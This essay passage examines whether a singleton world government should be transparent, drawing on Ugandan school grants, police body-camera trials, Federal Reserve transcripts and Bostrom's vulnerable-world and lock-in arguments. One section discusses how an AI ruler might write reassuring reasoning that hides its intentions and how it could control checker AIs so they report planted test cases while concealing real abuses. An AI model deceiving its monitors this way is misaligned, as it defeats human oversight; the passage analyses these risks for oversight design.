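Schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 percentage points more than schools without it, according to Hubbard's summary of the later analysis. That difference is about a quarter of the average rise of 58 points. Publicity may have caused more than a quarter of the improvement, because schools without newspapers could also learn about the grants from radio and public notices, but nobody knows how to divide the rest between publicity and the other reforms.

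Hubbard also points out that the total grant grew enormously. By his estimate, officials diverted about 6 billion shillings in 1995 and 7 billion in 2001, a fall of only 12% after inflation, even though their share of the grant fell much further. The share still seems informative, since a larger grant gave officials more to steal, and Hubbard thinks the losses would probably have grown without the new safeguards.

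An evaluation of a related grant for school buildings found that disclosure worked only where people were literate and assertive enough to respond, and that officials could buy off very poor communities. Some respected head teachers kept misusing money, often together with district officials.

Organizing still seems to work better when people also have information. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, in *Information is Power*, report two field experiments in Ugandan health care. Encouraging patients to hold clinics to account improved care and health when the patients also received report cards on staff performance, but had no effect without them. Together with Hubbard's examples, these results suggest that people need both the facts and the means to act on them.

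### Cameras on police officers

Police body cameras allow a cleaner test, because researchers can decide at random which officers wear them. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, compared about seven months of records for 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, who were assigned cameras and 1,035 who were not.

The officers mostly used the cameras as intended. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 for the others. But the cameras made little detectable difference to what the officers did. The main estimate was an increase of 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers per year (standard error 87), so the data fit anything from about 100 fewer to about 245 more. Complaints rose by 57 per 1,000 officers (standard error 41). Neither change was statistically significant, and the estimates for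 arrests and court outcomes were also inconclusive.

The cameras might have had effects that the trial missed. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so officers without cameras were sometimes filmed too. Bystanders were also filming the police on their phones. Yokum and colleagues looked for signs of both problems but found no change in either group's behaviour when the cameras arrived, and no effect at night, when fewer other cameras were around. The figures on force came from officers' own reports, so the trial couldn't detect a fall in unreported force.

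Later reviews are only slightly more encouraging. *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* (2020) found it unclear how or why cameras reduce complaints, and that existing research didn't establish whether they improve accountability. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, that review of 30 studies found that cameras may not substantially change most behaviour but may reduce force if officers have less freedom to switch them off.

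*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Across all the reforms, police use of force fell by 11%, but the confidence interval ran from a 25% fall to a 5% rise. The only significant reduction, 31%, came from two studies where officers or departments had volunteered. That is a small sample, and the result didn't differ significantly from the results for compulsory reforms. If voluntary reforms do work better, transparency may do less to restrain a ruler who is forced to accept it.

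The accountability chain may help explain these disappointing results. A camera makes disclosure more likely, but somebody still has to watch the video, judge the officer's conduct and impose a penalty. If the department rarely punishes anyone, even a perfect recording will have little effect. And if officers can choose when to record, they control the first link as well. *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* (Cain 2026) reports that New South Wales police promised in 2026 to make cameras compulsory whenever officers use a police power, after allegations that police there had covered up excessive force.

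The Washington trial also isn't a direct test of Brin's proposal, because the officers' videos went into a database and not to a public website. It tested whether wearing a camera changes how officers behave. The effect might be different if anyone in the city could watch.

### How much of this applies to a singleton?

Both the Ugandan officials and the Washington officers had superiors. In Uganda, the central government exposed the district officials, and could change how it paid them if they stole. Foreign donors pressured the central government. American police answer to city governments and courts. The people at the top of a singleton would have no superiors, and no donors or foreign governments to correct them.

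The evidence is therefore most relevant to the lower levels of a singleton's government. A well-meaning world government could publish what it sends to each region and let people there report missing money. This might prevent much local tyranny. But a despot could use the same method to stop governors from stealing taxes, so success at the lower levels wouldn't prove that openness restrained anyone at the top.

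The studies might underestimate what openness could do, because billions of people would care about an order from a world ruler, while hardly anyone outside a neighbourhood cares about a particular traffic stop. Publicity could therefore bring together far more people than it did in Washington. But the studies measured theft and everyday policing, and a ruler trying to keep absolute power has much more at stake than an officer facing a complaint. In the earlier formula, both p and G could be much higher, and nobody has measured C for a ruler without rivals.

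### Checking a ruler more capable than its subjects

People could fail to recognize an abuse by a ruler much more intelligent than they are, even if the singleton publishes everything, the records are genuine, and courts are ready to act.

A superintelligent ruler could take a series of harmless-looking steps that left nobody able to oppose it, even if everyone could see each step. Something similar happened in the board game Go in 2016, when the AI system AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. In one game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be decisive. Fisher says that Lee didn't realize he was losing until long after his defeat had become inevitable. The rules of Go are simple and everyone could see every stone, so neither disclosure nor verification was the problem.

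But people don't always need to understand a plan to check its results. A Ugandan head teacher didn't have to understand the national budget to see that the school's money was missing. A capable ruler could publish many figures like the school's funding, and ordinary people could compare them with what they saw. This would work well for missing grants or hidden prisons, but badly for a plan whose harm appears only when it's too late to respond.

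If the ruler is an AI, reading its reasoning might give earlier warning. Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can search it for signs of bad intentions. Experiments since 2025 suggest this is useful but unreliable, because the written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. A more capable system might also learn to write reasoning that reassures its readers.

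People could use other AI systems to check the ruler. Fisher proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to oversee an executive that also relies on it, with humans still in charge. The checkers might not need to be as capable as the ruler, since finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than inventing the plan. But if people can't follow the ruler's reasoning, they may not be able to follow a checker's either, and would have to take its verdict partly on trust.

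The checkers deserve more trust if they are independent of each other and of the ruler. Suppose there are three, and each misses 20% of abuses. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of abuses will get past all three. If they share a blind spot because they had the same training, as many as 20% could. If the ruler controls them, they could miss every abuse it wants to hide.

Planting invented abuses in the records would test whether the checkers find and report them. But a ruler that controlled the checkers and could recognize the planted cases could have them report those and conceal the real ones. Passing the test would therefore show only that the checkers were competent. Showing that they were also honest would require somebody other than the ruler to train them, run the computers they depend on and decide when to switch them off.

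## What are the reasons for letting a singleton keep secrets?

A completely open singleton might teach people how to make weapons, discourage its officials from speaking frankly, or reveal how everyone voted. These are serious reasons for secrecy. But each justifies hiding only some of what a ruler might want to hide, so accepting one doesn't mean accepting secrecy in general.

### Dangerous knowledge

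A singleton that protects people from weapons of mass destruction will probably know a lot about how to make them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why this knowledge could be so dangerous by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

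Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which the world is in now, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nobody can reliably solve the gravest coordination problems between states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

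In his main example, an atomic bomb can be made from just a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If bombs had been that easy to make, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this quiet. But he couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing related work without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government that banned the research would have had the same problem, because it couldn't have explained the ban in any detail.

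A singleton could have a good reason to hide recipes for weapons. It might also want to hide how it detects attempts to make them, although Bostrom doesn't discuss this. If it monitors purchases of certain laboratory equipment, a terrorist who knows which equipment can buy something else. Tax authorities publish the tax code but tend not to reveal exactly how they choose whom to audit, for much the same reason.

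One reply is that this kind of secrecy doesn't last. Bostrom himself calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because other people can rediscover the idea and anyone who knows it can publish it. If 500 people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that it gets out is more than 99%. (Bostrom adds that we wouldn't hear about the most successful attempts at censorship, so the known failures may give too gloomy a picture.)

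Secrecy also limits how many people can work on defences and makes drastic policies hard to challenge. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought that letting a few experts declare topics off-limits protected the nuclear establishment from criticism.

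Good surveillance might make it less important to keep weapon designs secret. If a singleton could track every gram of uranium, publishing the design of a uranium bomb would do little harm, since nobody could build one unnoticed. But this works badly for weapons made from common materials such as glass and batteries, and it requires the singleton to watch people more closely in order to keep fewer secrets from them.

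Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this, and he worries that planning around unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. His doubts are a good reason not to grant a ruler broad powers of secrecy in advance, but a weaker reason to publish a particular recipe for such damage when everyone who has read it agrees it would work.

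Bostrom's proposals for safeguards concern surveillance more than secrecy. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers decide how to respond. Other people and AI systems monitor the officers. He also suggests "structured transparency", where several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate and each official sees only what she needs. He thinks this could make the system somewhat resistant to abuse, but warns that the system might have design flaws or inspire imitations without the same safeguards.

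Despite its name, structured transparency mainly limits what officials can see of the people and does little to make the officials themselves visible. A variant that Bostrom mentions in a note does better. When the software flags something, it sends an anonymized video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities get the case only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. If the videos began to show political meetings instead of people handling chemicals, many ordinary people would notice, without having to learn a dangerous recipe. The ruler could still send political cases through another channel, so people would need a way to check that no such channel existed.

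A singleton has a strong reason to hide dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a bomb, but this covers only a narrow class of facts. It doesn't justify hiding how many homes the police searched last year or who is in prison, since those facts wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

### Frank debate

Officials might also make better decisions when nobody can see what they choose. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows how this can happen even if the officials are honest. In his model, an agent who wants to look competent acts on behalf of a principal, such as an investor or the public. The principal sees either only the consequence of the agent's action or both the action and its consequence.

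Prat's numerical example can be retold as a story about investing. A fund manager has to choose between A and B. Only one will pay off, and each is equally likely to be the one. Half of all managers are skilled, but neither the managers nor the investors know which half. A skilled manager's research always points to A when A is going to pay off, but is no better than a coin toss when B is. An unskilled manager's research is always a coin toss.

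Suppose the investors can see what the manager chose, and expect managers to follow their research. They will judge the manager like this:

| Manager's choice | What pays off | Chance that the manager is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 67% |
| A | B | 50% |
| B | A | 0% |
| B | B | 50% |

When investors can see which option a manager chose, choosing A never looks worse than choosing B, and it looks much better if A pays off. So a manager whose research points to B has a reason to choose A anyway. If every manager does this, they are right only half the time, and the investors learn nothing about who is skilled. But if the investors see only whether the choice paid off, managers do best by following their research. They are then right five times out of eight, and a success raises a manager's chance of being skilled to 60%.

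The same thing could happen to a singleton's advisers. If clever advisers are known for raising the alarm about a possible epidemic, an adviser with good evidence that there is no epidemic might raise it anyway to seem clever.

The model supports less secrecy than it may seem to. Prat finds that seeing consequences is beneficial, and his argument for hiding actions applies only when one choice looks like a sufficiently stronger sign of talent than the other. The managers in his model also don't steal or try to make themselves impossible to dismiss, and whether a ruler does these things is the main thing people need to know. Investors can wait for the results and then hire someone else, but some of a singleton's decisions might be impossible to reverse by the time their results appear.

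### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The committee that sets American interest rates provides some evidence. The Federal Reserve had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish those of future meetings after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

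Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested whether he was right. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after, concentrating on the 19 members serving when it happened. They counted words, questions and numbers, and estimated what each member was talking about with a statistical method that groups words into topics. They also separated the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, from the debate about what to do, where members have to respond to the chairman's proposal.

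After the change, the meetings became more scripted, as Greenspan had feared. In the policy debate, members spoke about 30% more words and used more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

The economy was changing over the same period, so a simple comparison can't show that publicity caused these changes. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed. Newer members have a greater need to build a reputation, so publicity should affect them more. It seems to have affected them in two ways. In the prepared discussion, they used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than their experienced colleagues, which suggests they were doing more homework. In the policy debate, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan. These differences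 mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison as if the change had happened in 1990.

To compare the benefit of better preparation with the harm from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics each member raised predicted what other members talked about later. By this measure, newer members became more influential, including over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably at least as large as the harm.

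That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. A topic can catch on because it is safe to discuss on the record, and the study didn't measure whether interest rates were set any better. The Fed also isn't much like a government that wants to escape its critics. Still, the results count against the claim that publicity simply ruins debate. They suggest that a singleton could publish the evidence and forecasts its officials bring to a meeting while giving them some privacy to argue about what to do.

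### Reasons that outsiders can't follow

An experienced nurse might move a patient to intensive care because he "looks wrong", hours before any measurement confirms it. If she has to justify every transfer to a public board, she may start waiting for the measurements.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes this problem in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022). He builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that transparency leads people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks something worse can happen:

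1. Experts often have good reasons that people without their training can't understand or assess.
2. If experts must justify themselves to the public, they need reasons that the public can follow.
3. So they are under pressure to do only what they can justify in those terms.
4. They then stop acting on some of their best reasons, and the public loses part of the benefit of having experts.

An expert who deceives is at least still free to do the right thing, whereas in Nguyen's example the nurse is honest and the patient gets worse care.

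The Fed's transcripts may contain an example. Hansen and colleagues interpret the increased use of numbers as a sign of harder work. But it could also have increased if central bankers who relied on a feel for the economy, built up over decades, switched to statistics because statistics are easier to defend in public.

Nguyen doesn't conclude that experts should be left alone, because the pressure that drives out their good reasons also exposes corruption and bias. He thinks we can only make painful compromises between protecting those reasons and exposing misconduct. People can't tell from "you wouldn't understand" whether an official is honest or corrupt. They can sometimes check results instead, as the Ugandan head teachers did, or ask other experts, although those experts are less reassuring if a singleton employs all of them.

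A superintelligent ruler would make the compromise harder, because we would lose much of the benefit of its intelligence if it acted only on reasons we understood. We could require more explanation for some decisions than for others. For example, we could let it design medicines by methods we don't understand and judge it by whether patients recover, but refuse to let it change its own powers, or the procedures for replacing it, without reasons we could follow. This rule would probably block some useful reforms, but it still seems worth having.

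### Secret ballots and unpopular opinions

Under mutual transparency, where rulers and ruled can observe each other equally, ordinary people would lose their secrets too. A commenter on *The Transparent Society* relayed an objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. If voters can prove how they voted, others can pay them to vote a certain way, and they may fear retribution for making the wrong choice. With a secret ballot, a voter can take a bribe and still vote as she likes, so there is little point in offering one. Before Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, landlords could find out how their tenants had voted, and some evicted tenants over their votes.

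The need for secret ballots is a very good objection to complete mutual transparency, but it doesn't give a singleton any reason to hide its own conduct. The singleton could publish the count from every polling station, and let opposing parties watch the counting, without revealing anyone's vote.

The case is harder for people who are both rulers and ruled, such as members of parliament. Voters usually want to know how their representatives voted. But suppose a singleton's parliament is deciding whether to remove a president who controls the police. If the vote is public and she stays in office, she will know whom to punish. A secret vote would hide from the public which members had defended her, but it would also protect her opponents, so it might do more than a public vote to restrain her.

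Mutual transparency could also let a majority impose its opinions on everyone else. Bostrom worries that under surveillance, people with unpopular beliefs would lose the protection of anonymity, and others would become bland and cautious because everything they said was on the record. *The Transparent Society* acknowledges the danger of new, extremely strong orthodoxies but suggests that visibility might weaken them, because there would be heretics everywhere and people would have to get used to them. One reader replied that online mobs already attack people under their own names, and that anonymity is a great defence against them.

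Whether exposure helps or harms heretics may depend on how many there are. If 40% of people secretly reject the official religion, exposure could free them, because each would discover how many others agreed. If only 1% do, exposure would mostly help the other 99% find them. Small minorities therefore have the most to lose, and under a singleton they couldn't escape to another country. This is a strong reason to protect private life, but it doesn't apply to what officials do in office.

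### When there are no rivals

Governments often say they need secrets because of other governments. *The Transparent Society* compares an open state at war with a secretive one to a chess player who can see only some of her opponent's pieces while he sees all of hers. A singleton has no such opponent, so it doesn't need to hide war plans from a foreign army or its negotiating position from a foreign minister.

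Most of the other reasons for secrecy would still apply in a world without rival states. Prat distinguishes between hiding information because a third party would use it against the public and hiding it because publicity would distort an official's decisions. Officials would still care about their reputations, so publicity could still distort their decisions. Experts would still have reasons that are hard to explain, and voters would still need protection from bribes and threats.

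Dangerous knowledge would still be dangerous under a singleton, because the threat in Bostrom's easy bomb story comes from individuals and small groups. A singleton might be better at hiding such knowledge. In the story, the secret escapes partly because spies pass it to foreign governments and scientists in other countries rediscover it. A singleton would have no foreign governments to worry about and could restrict research everywhere. But this would also make it easier to hide things that people ought to know.

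Military secrecy changes most under a singleton, because there are no foreign armies left to hide weapons from. A singleton might still want to hide its weapons in case rebels tried to seize them. But it would then be keeping them secret specifically from its own citizens, which ordinary states do as a side effect of hiding them from foreign armies, and some of those citizens might have good reason to resist. It seems reasonable for the singleton to keep launch codes and exact locations secret, but it is much harder to justify hiding how many weapons it has, what they can do, or who can order their use.

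### Delay, inspectors and public rules

Releasing records after a delay works well for information that is sensitive only for a while, such as the date of a police raid, but not for a recipe that will be just as dangerous in fifty years. A five-year delay also didn't fully restore frankness at the Fed, where members still changed how they spoke. A longer delay might make them more comfortable, but five years is already a long time to wait for records if officials are using that time to take over the courts.

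Another option is to let sworn inspectors see the secrets and report whether the ruler is abusing them. Sandberg (2013) discussed such oversight in *Secret snakes biting their own tails*, after the revelations of mass surveillance by the United States. He thinks overseers can convince the public only if they show that they haven't been captured by the people they oversee, can get the information they need, and use it to make decisions. Many elected leaders had apparently known about the surveillance and accepted it. Sandberg points out that an untrustworthy government would also claim to have proper oversight.

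He suggests that somebody should at least be able to make spot checks inside the secret domain. If 1% of a singleton's secret files conceal an abuse, inspectors who open 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if officials choose the files, or can keep the worst ones off the list that inspectors sample from, the inspectors may find nothing however many they open. Sandberg has a similar doubt about governments that declassify a few documents to show that they have behaved well. The checks should also be unannounced. Prat notes that fund managers can rearrange their investments just before they have to disclose them, a practice called window dressing.

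In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a government may keep a secret only if the decision to keep that kind of secret is itself public, so that citizens and their representatives can debate it. This is almost the opposite of Sidgwick's view that those who believe in secret exceptions should keep that belief fairly secret too. Thompson's rule also excludes a singleton that hides its own existence.

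Sandberg shows that without such a rule, both the evidence and the reasons for hiding it can be secret, and then nobody outside can judge whether the policy is worthwhile. Even honest rulers suffer from this. American law could forbid technology companies to reveal that the government had asked them for data, so the public had no reason to believe a company that truthfully denied receiving a request.

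Most of the reasonable secrets pass Thompson's test easily. Everyone knows that ballots are secret, and why. A singleton could announce that its advisers meet in private, or that it doesn't publish which purchases alert its inspectors, and people could debate both policies. It could also say who approves each kind of secret and when the secrecy ends.

Bostrom's easy bomb is a more difficult case, because the public reason for the secret could help to reveal it. If a government announces a ban on experiments with glass, metal and electricity, physics students will soon work out why. It could avoid this by announcing only that it censors "instructions for weapons of mass destruction", but the broader the category, the more a dishonest official can hide in it. The best compromise is probably to publish the broad category and let independent inspectors check at random that each secret belongs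 there. The public would then know what kinds of secrets the ruler may keep, and would have to trust the inspectors only about what the files contain.

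## Would a transparent singleton stay transparent?

Suppose the founders of a world government publish its records, let independent inspectors into its archives and keep only the kinds of secrets that the public has agreed to. Two hundred years later, their successors could close the archives, and no foreign power could object. The commenter on *Singleton* who defended the relevance of transparency pointed out that the value of this openness depends on how long it lasts.

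Openness could develop in three ways:

- It could stay roughly where it starts, because officials go on doing what their predecessors did.
- It could drift to the same level whatever the start. Perhaps every government without rivals slides into secrecy, or perhaps people always get hold of the records in the end.
- It could end up high or low depending on the start, with small early differences growing into large ones.

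### Small risks over a long time

Suppose an open singleton has a 0.1% chance of becoming a tyranny each year and a secretive one has a 0.5% chance, and that a tyranny never ends once it begins. (These numbers are invented.) In any one year the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. But if the yearly risk is r, the chance of a tyranny within n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Over 200 years, this comes to about 18% for the open singleton and 63% for the secretive one. The table compares this result with two cases in which the difference in openness disappears after 20 years.

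| What happens to openness | Tyranny within 200 years, open start | Tyranny within 200 years, secretive start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each singleton stays as it began | 18% | 63% | 45 points |
| Both are secretive after 20 years | 60% | 63% | 3 points |
| Both are open after 20 years | 18% | 24% | 6 points |

Founders can greatly reduce the danger by insisting on openness, but only if it lasts. If it fades within a generation, they gain very little and might have done better to work on something else.

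Even a low yearly risk adds up. Over 5,000 years, the open singleton's chance of becoming a tyranny is above 99%. Someone who cares about the very long run therefore needs the yearly risk to keep falling, and staying as open as it was at the start may not be enough for a government to achieve that.

### A tipping point

A small model shows how a singleton's final level of openness could depend on where it starts. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real government.

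Let openness run from 0, where officials publish nothing, to 1, where they publish everything. An official with something embarrassing on file can publish it or hide it. Hiding it is worth 1 to her, but she pays a penalty of 2 if somebody finds out. Detection is easier in an open government, because auditors can compare her story with other published records and her colleagues are used to answering questions. To keep things simple, let the chance of detection equal the level of openness. She then hides the file if

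1 > openness × 2,

which is true whenever openness is below 0.5. Suppose openness falls by 0.1 each year when hiding pays and rises by 0.1 when it doesn't.

| Year | Government that starts at 0.6 | Government that starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The two governments have the same laws and equally selfish officials, and they start only 0.2 apart, but within four years one publishes everything and the other publishes nothing.

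The tipping point is the gain from hiding divided by the penalty. If the penalty rises to 4, the tipping point falls to 0.25 and both governments become fully open. If the penalty is below 1, hiding is worthwhile even in a fully open government, so both end in secrecy. The size of the penalty therefore determines whether both governments reach the same outcome or whether each one's outcome depends on how open it was at the start.

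Openness can also hold steady. Suppose officials' gains from hiding are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and next year's openness is the share of officials who choose to publish this year. With a penalty of 2 and openness at 0.6, the officials who publish are those who would gain less than 1.2 (2 × 0.6) from hiding. They make up 60% of officials, so openness stays at 0.6. Likewise, a government that starts at 0.4 stays at 0.4. But if the penalty is even slightly lower, at 1.8, openness shrinks by a tenth every year and halves about every seven years. So if a real government's openness held steady for centuries, the cause would probably be something other than officials' calculations, such as habit or a constitution that is hard to amend.

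Emergencies are dangerous when there is a tipping point. If a pandemic leads the government that began at 0.6 to cut its openness to 0.45 for a year, it will keep becoming less open after the pandemic ends, because it now benefits from hiding information. A government that began at 0.9 could lose the same amount of openness and recover.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the penalty stays the same. A singleton's rulers could pardon officials who hide things, or dismiss the prosecutors. If they cut the penalty from 2 to 0.9, even a fully open government would start to close. So starting above the tipping point protects openness only if the rulers can't move that point.

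### The case for lock-in

Lock-in means that an institution or a set of values can no longer be changed for a very long time. Bostrom thinks a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a much more detailed argument. It assumes that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument goes roughly as follows:

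1. A regime could store its goals without losing any detail. Writing can't do this, since nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. But a stored digital mind could answer questions about new situations. Error-correcting codes would repair small faults in the data, and copies kept around the world would survive any local disaster.
2. The regime could build AI systems that competently pursue those goals. They would need to be only about as capable as humans. They could also be inefficient, because a regime without rivals could ban anything that might outcompete them.
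3. It could prevent the goals from drifting. Faced with a hard question, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different order and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have other systems supervise them. In the extreme case, it could halt any philosophy or technology that might unsettle them.
4. It could prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Loyal AI systems could do every job the regime depended on, and there could be enough of them to watch everybody else.
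5. So a regime that starts with uncontested military and economic dominance could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

Forethought considers the steps about storage and overthrow solid. It is less sure about the two in between, because nobody can yet make AI systems reliably loyal or rule out every source of drift. The main exceptions it sees are contact with a powerful alien civilization and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. It claims only that such a regime is feasible, and perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise.

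The argument applies to openness as much as to secrecy. *AGI and Lock-in* says a regime could preserve goals such as making future decisions democratically, and suggests that the best kind of stable institution might be one that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change. People can't vote sensibly without knowing what their government does, so founders who wanted to preserve democracy would also have to preserve a good deal of openness.

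But the same methods would work for a secretive regime. They rely heavily on tools for reading the thoughts of AI systems. These tools would make the systems transparent to the institution without showing the public anything. The methods would also prevent leaks by officials with a conscience, one of the main ways secrets get out of ordinary governments.

A locked-in singleton might also stay open because openness no longer threatens it. Authoritarian governments today censor ideas that could turn soldiers or officials against them. Forethought thinks a regime with loyal AI systems would mostly not need to, since the rest of the population couldn't endanger it whatever they believed. The ruler would then gain very little from hiding things, and people might have full access to the archives without ever being able to act on what they read.

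### From ten years to forever

A regime could use a short period of entrenchment to secure a longer one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, introduces the term "lock-in escape velocity" for this. His post *bootstrapping to viatopia* gives the example of world government leaders who at first can be fairly sure of staying in power for only about ten years. If they use those years to make their hold on power safer in the next period, they may never face a period in which they are likely to fall.

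If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power each decade, their chance of keeping it for 200 years is only 12%. If they instead halve the risk every decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power, and most of the risk falls in the first thirty years.

By the same arithmetic, openness could last indefinitely if its defenders can make it safer each decade, even though the chance of losing it in any given decade never falls to zero. The outcome may depend on whether the rulers or the people watching them gain power faster.

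In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists several developments that could have extremely persistent effects, including AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power, but he isn't very confident that they will happen. Overall, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much the possible futures differ, will fall by about a third this century. That would be an enormous change for one century, but most of the variance would remain.

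### Are dictatorships attractors?

An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards and then stay in. If tyranny were an attractor, every singleton might end up there, however open it was at the start. Armstrong looked informally through modern history for signs of this and tentatively concluded that dictatorships are not attractors, because they aren't very stable. Robespierre fell, conditions relaxed after Stalin and Mao died, and the Soviet Union adopted glasnost, a policy of greater openness, from within. Britain and the United States became much more democratic during the nineteenth century.

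Armstrong also had the impression that regimes were especially likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent change, and unlikely to take a severe turn for the worse after the first few generations of leaders. If that's right, the risk of tyranny is higher in the early decades than later. If the risk were 0.5% a year for the first fifty years and 0.05% a year after that, the chance of a tyranny within 200 years would be about 28%, compared with 63% at a constant 0.5%.

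Whether tyrannies end also matters a great deal. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of ending in any year, and so lasts fifty years on average. In the long run, a singleton with a 0.1% yearly risk of becoming a tyranny would spend about 5% of its time as one, and a singleton with a 0.5% risk would spend 20%. Transparency would still be worth having, but losing it would not be a permanent catastrophe.

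Armstrong calls all this "a very informal picture" and acknowledges counterexamples, including the Fascist and Nazi takeovers of democracies. He left out popular revolutions because a global tyranny with modern surveillance should be able to withstand them. His remaining examples may not apply to a single world power either, since they may have depended on the existence of other states. He wonders whether Britain would have become more democratic without revolutionary France nearby, and whether the Eastern bloc would have collapsed if its people had had nowhere to flee to.

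*AGI and Lock-in* goes further and argues that several causes of past instability might matter much less in the future, such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign rivals, AI systems don't age, and a military without human soldiers would have none who could join a coup. Caplan's two explanations for why totalitarian regimes softened, freer neighbours and new leaders taking over, would no longer apply.

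Succession may matter less than Caplan thinks. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons. But the average can hide exceptions such as Stalin and Mao, who both died in office.

Armstrong's examples are therefore most reassuring about a singleton run by mortal people with human armies, and provide very little evidence about one run by loyal machines. He is also wary of theories that predict a final state, because they don't predict when it will arrive, and new technology may change the situation first. The tipping-point model has this weakness. Its governments reach their final states in four years only because the model moves openness by 0.1 a year.

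### Economic figures and the fall of governments

The most systematic evidence is about a narrow kind of openness, publishing economic and social statistics. *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2017) argues that publishing them makes democracies more stable and autocracies less so.

In a democracy, voters without good statistics have to judge the government largely by their own experience. They may vote out a competent leader because they just lost their jobs, or keep an incompetent one because they had a lucky year. Good public statistics make both mistakes less common. When people can rely on elections to remove bad leaders, they have less reason to protest in the streets or welcome a coup.

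Autocracies don't have elections that work like this, so discontented people have to consider protest. Protesting is dangerous in a small group and much safer in a crowd of a million, so each person wants to know whether others will join in. If the government publishes figures showing that the economy has shrunk, everyone learns that the government is failing and that everyone else knows it.

To test the theory, Hollyer and colleagues scored 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 on whether their governments reported 240 statistics that the World Bank collects. The scores allow for some statistics being harder to report than others, and give more weight to those that best distinguish open governments from closed ones. Democracies with higher scores were less likely to collapse into autocracy. Their leaders were also less likely to lose power by irregular means, such as coups, and more likely to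 lose it by constitutional ones.

Among autocracies, the team estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a 40–50% higher risk that a revolt or a transition to democracy would end the regime. More open autocracies also had more strikes and demonstrations, but they didn't have more assassinations or guerrilla movements, and coups seemed rarer. That pattern fits the theory, since a coup doesn't require mass participation. The evidence for the higher risk of collapse is only moderately strong, because chance alone would produce a link that large between 5% and 17% of the time, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

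*Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) revised the index, extending it to 2015 and adding 24 countries, mostly former Soviet states. The old version had shown openness falling around the world after 2005, especially during the financial crisis. Most of that apparent fall reflected missing data, because governments often send in figures years late and the World Bank fills the gaps afterwards. The old and new scores correlate at only 0.78, but the team reports that its earlier results overwhelmingly hold with the new scores.

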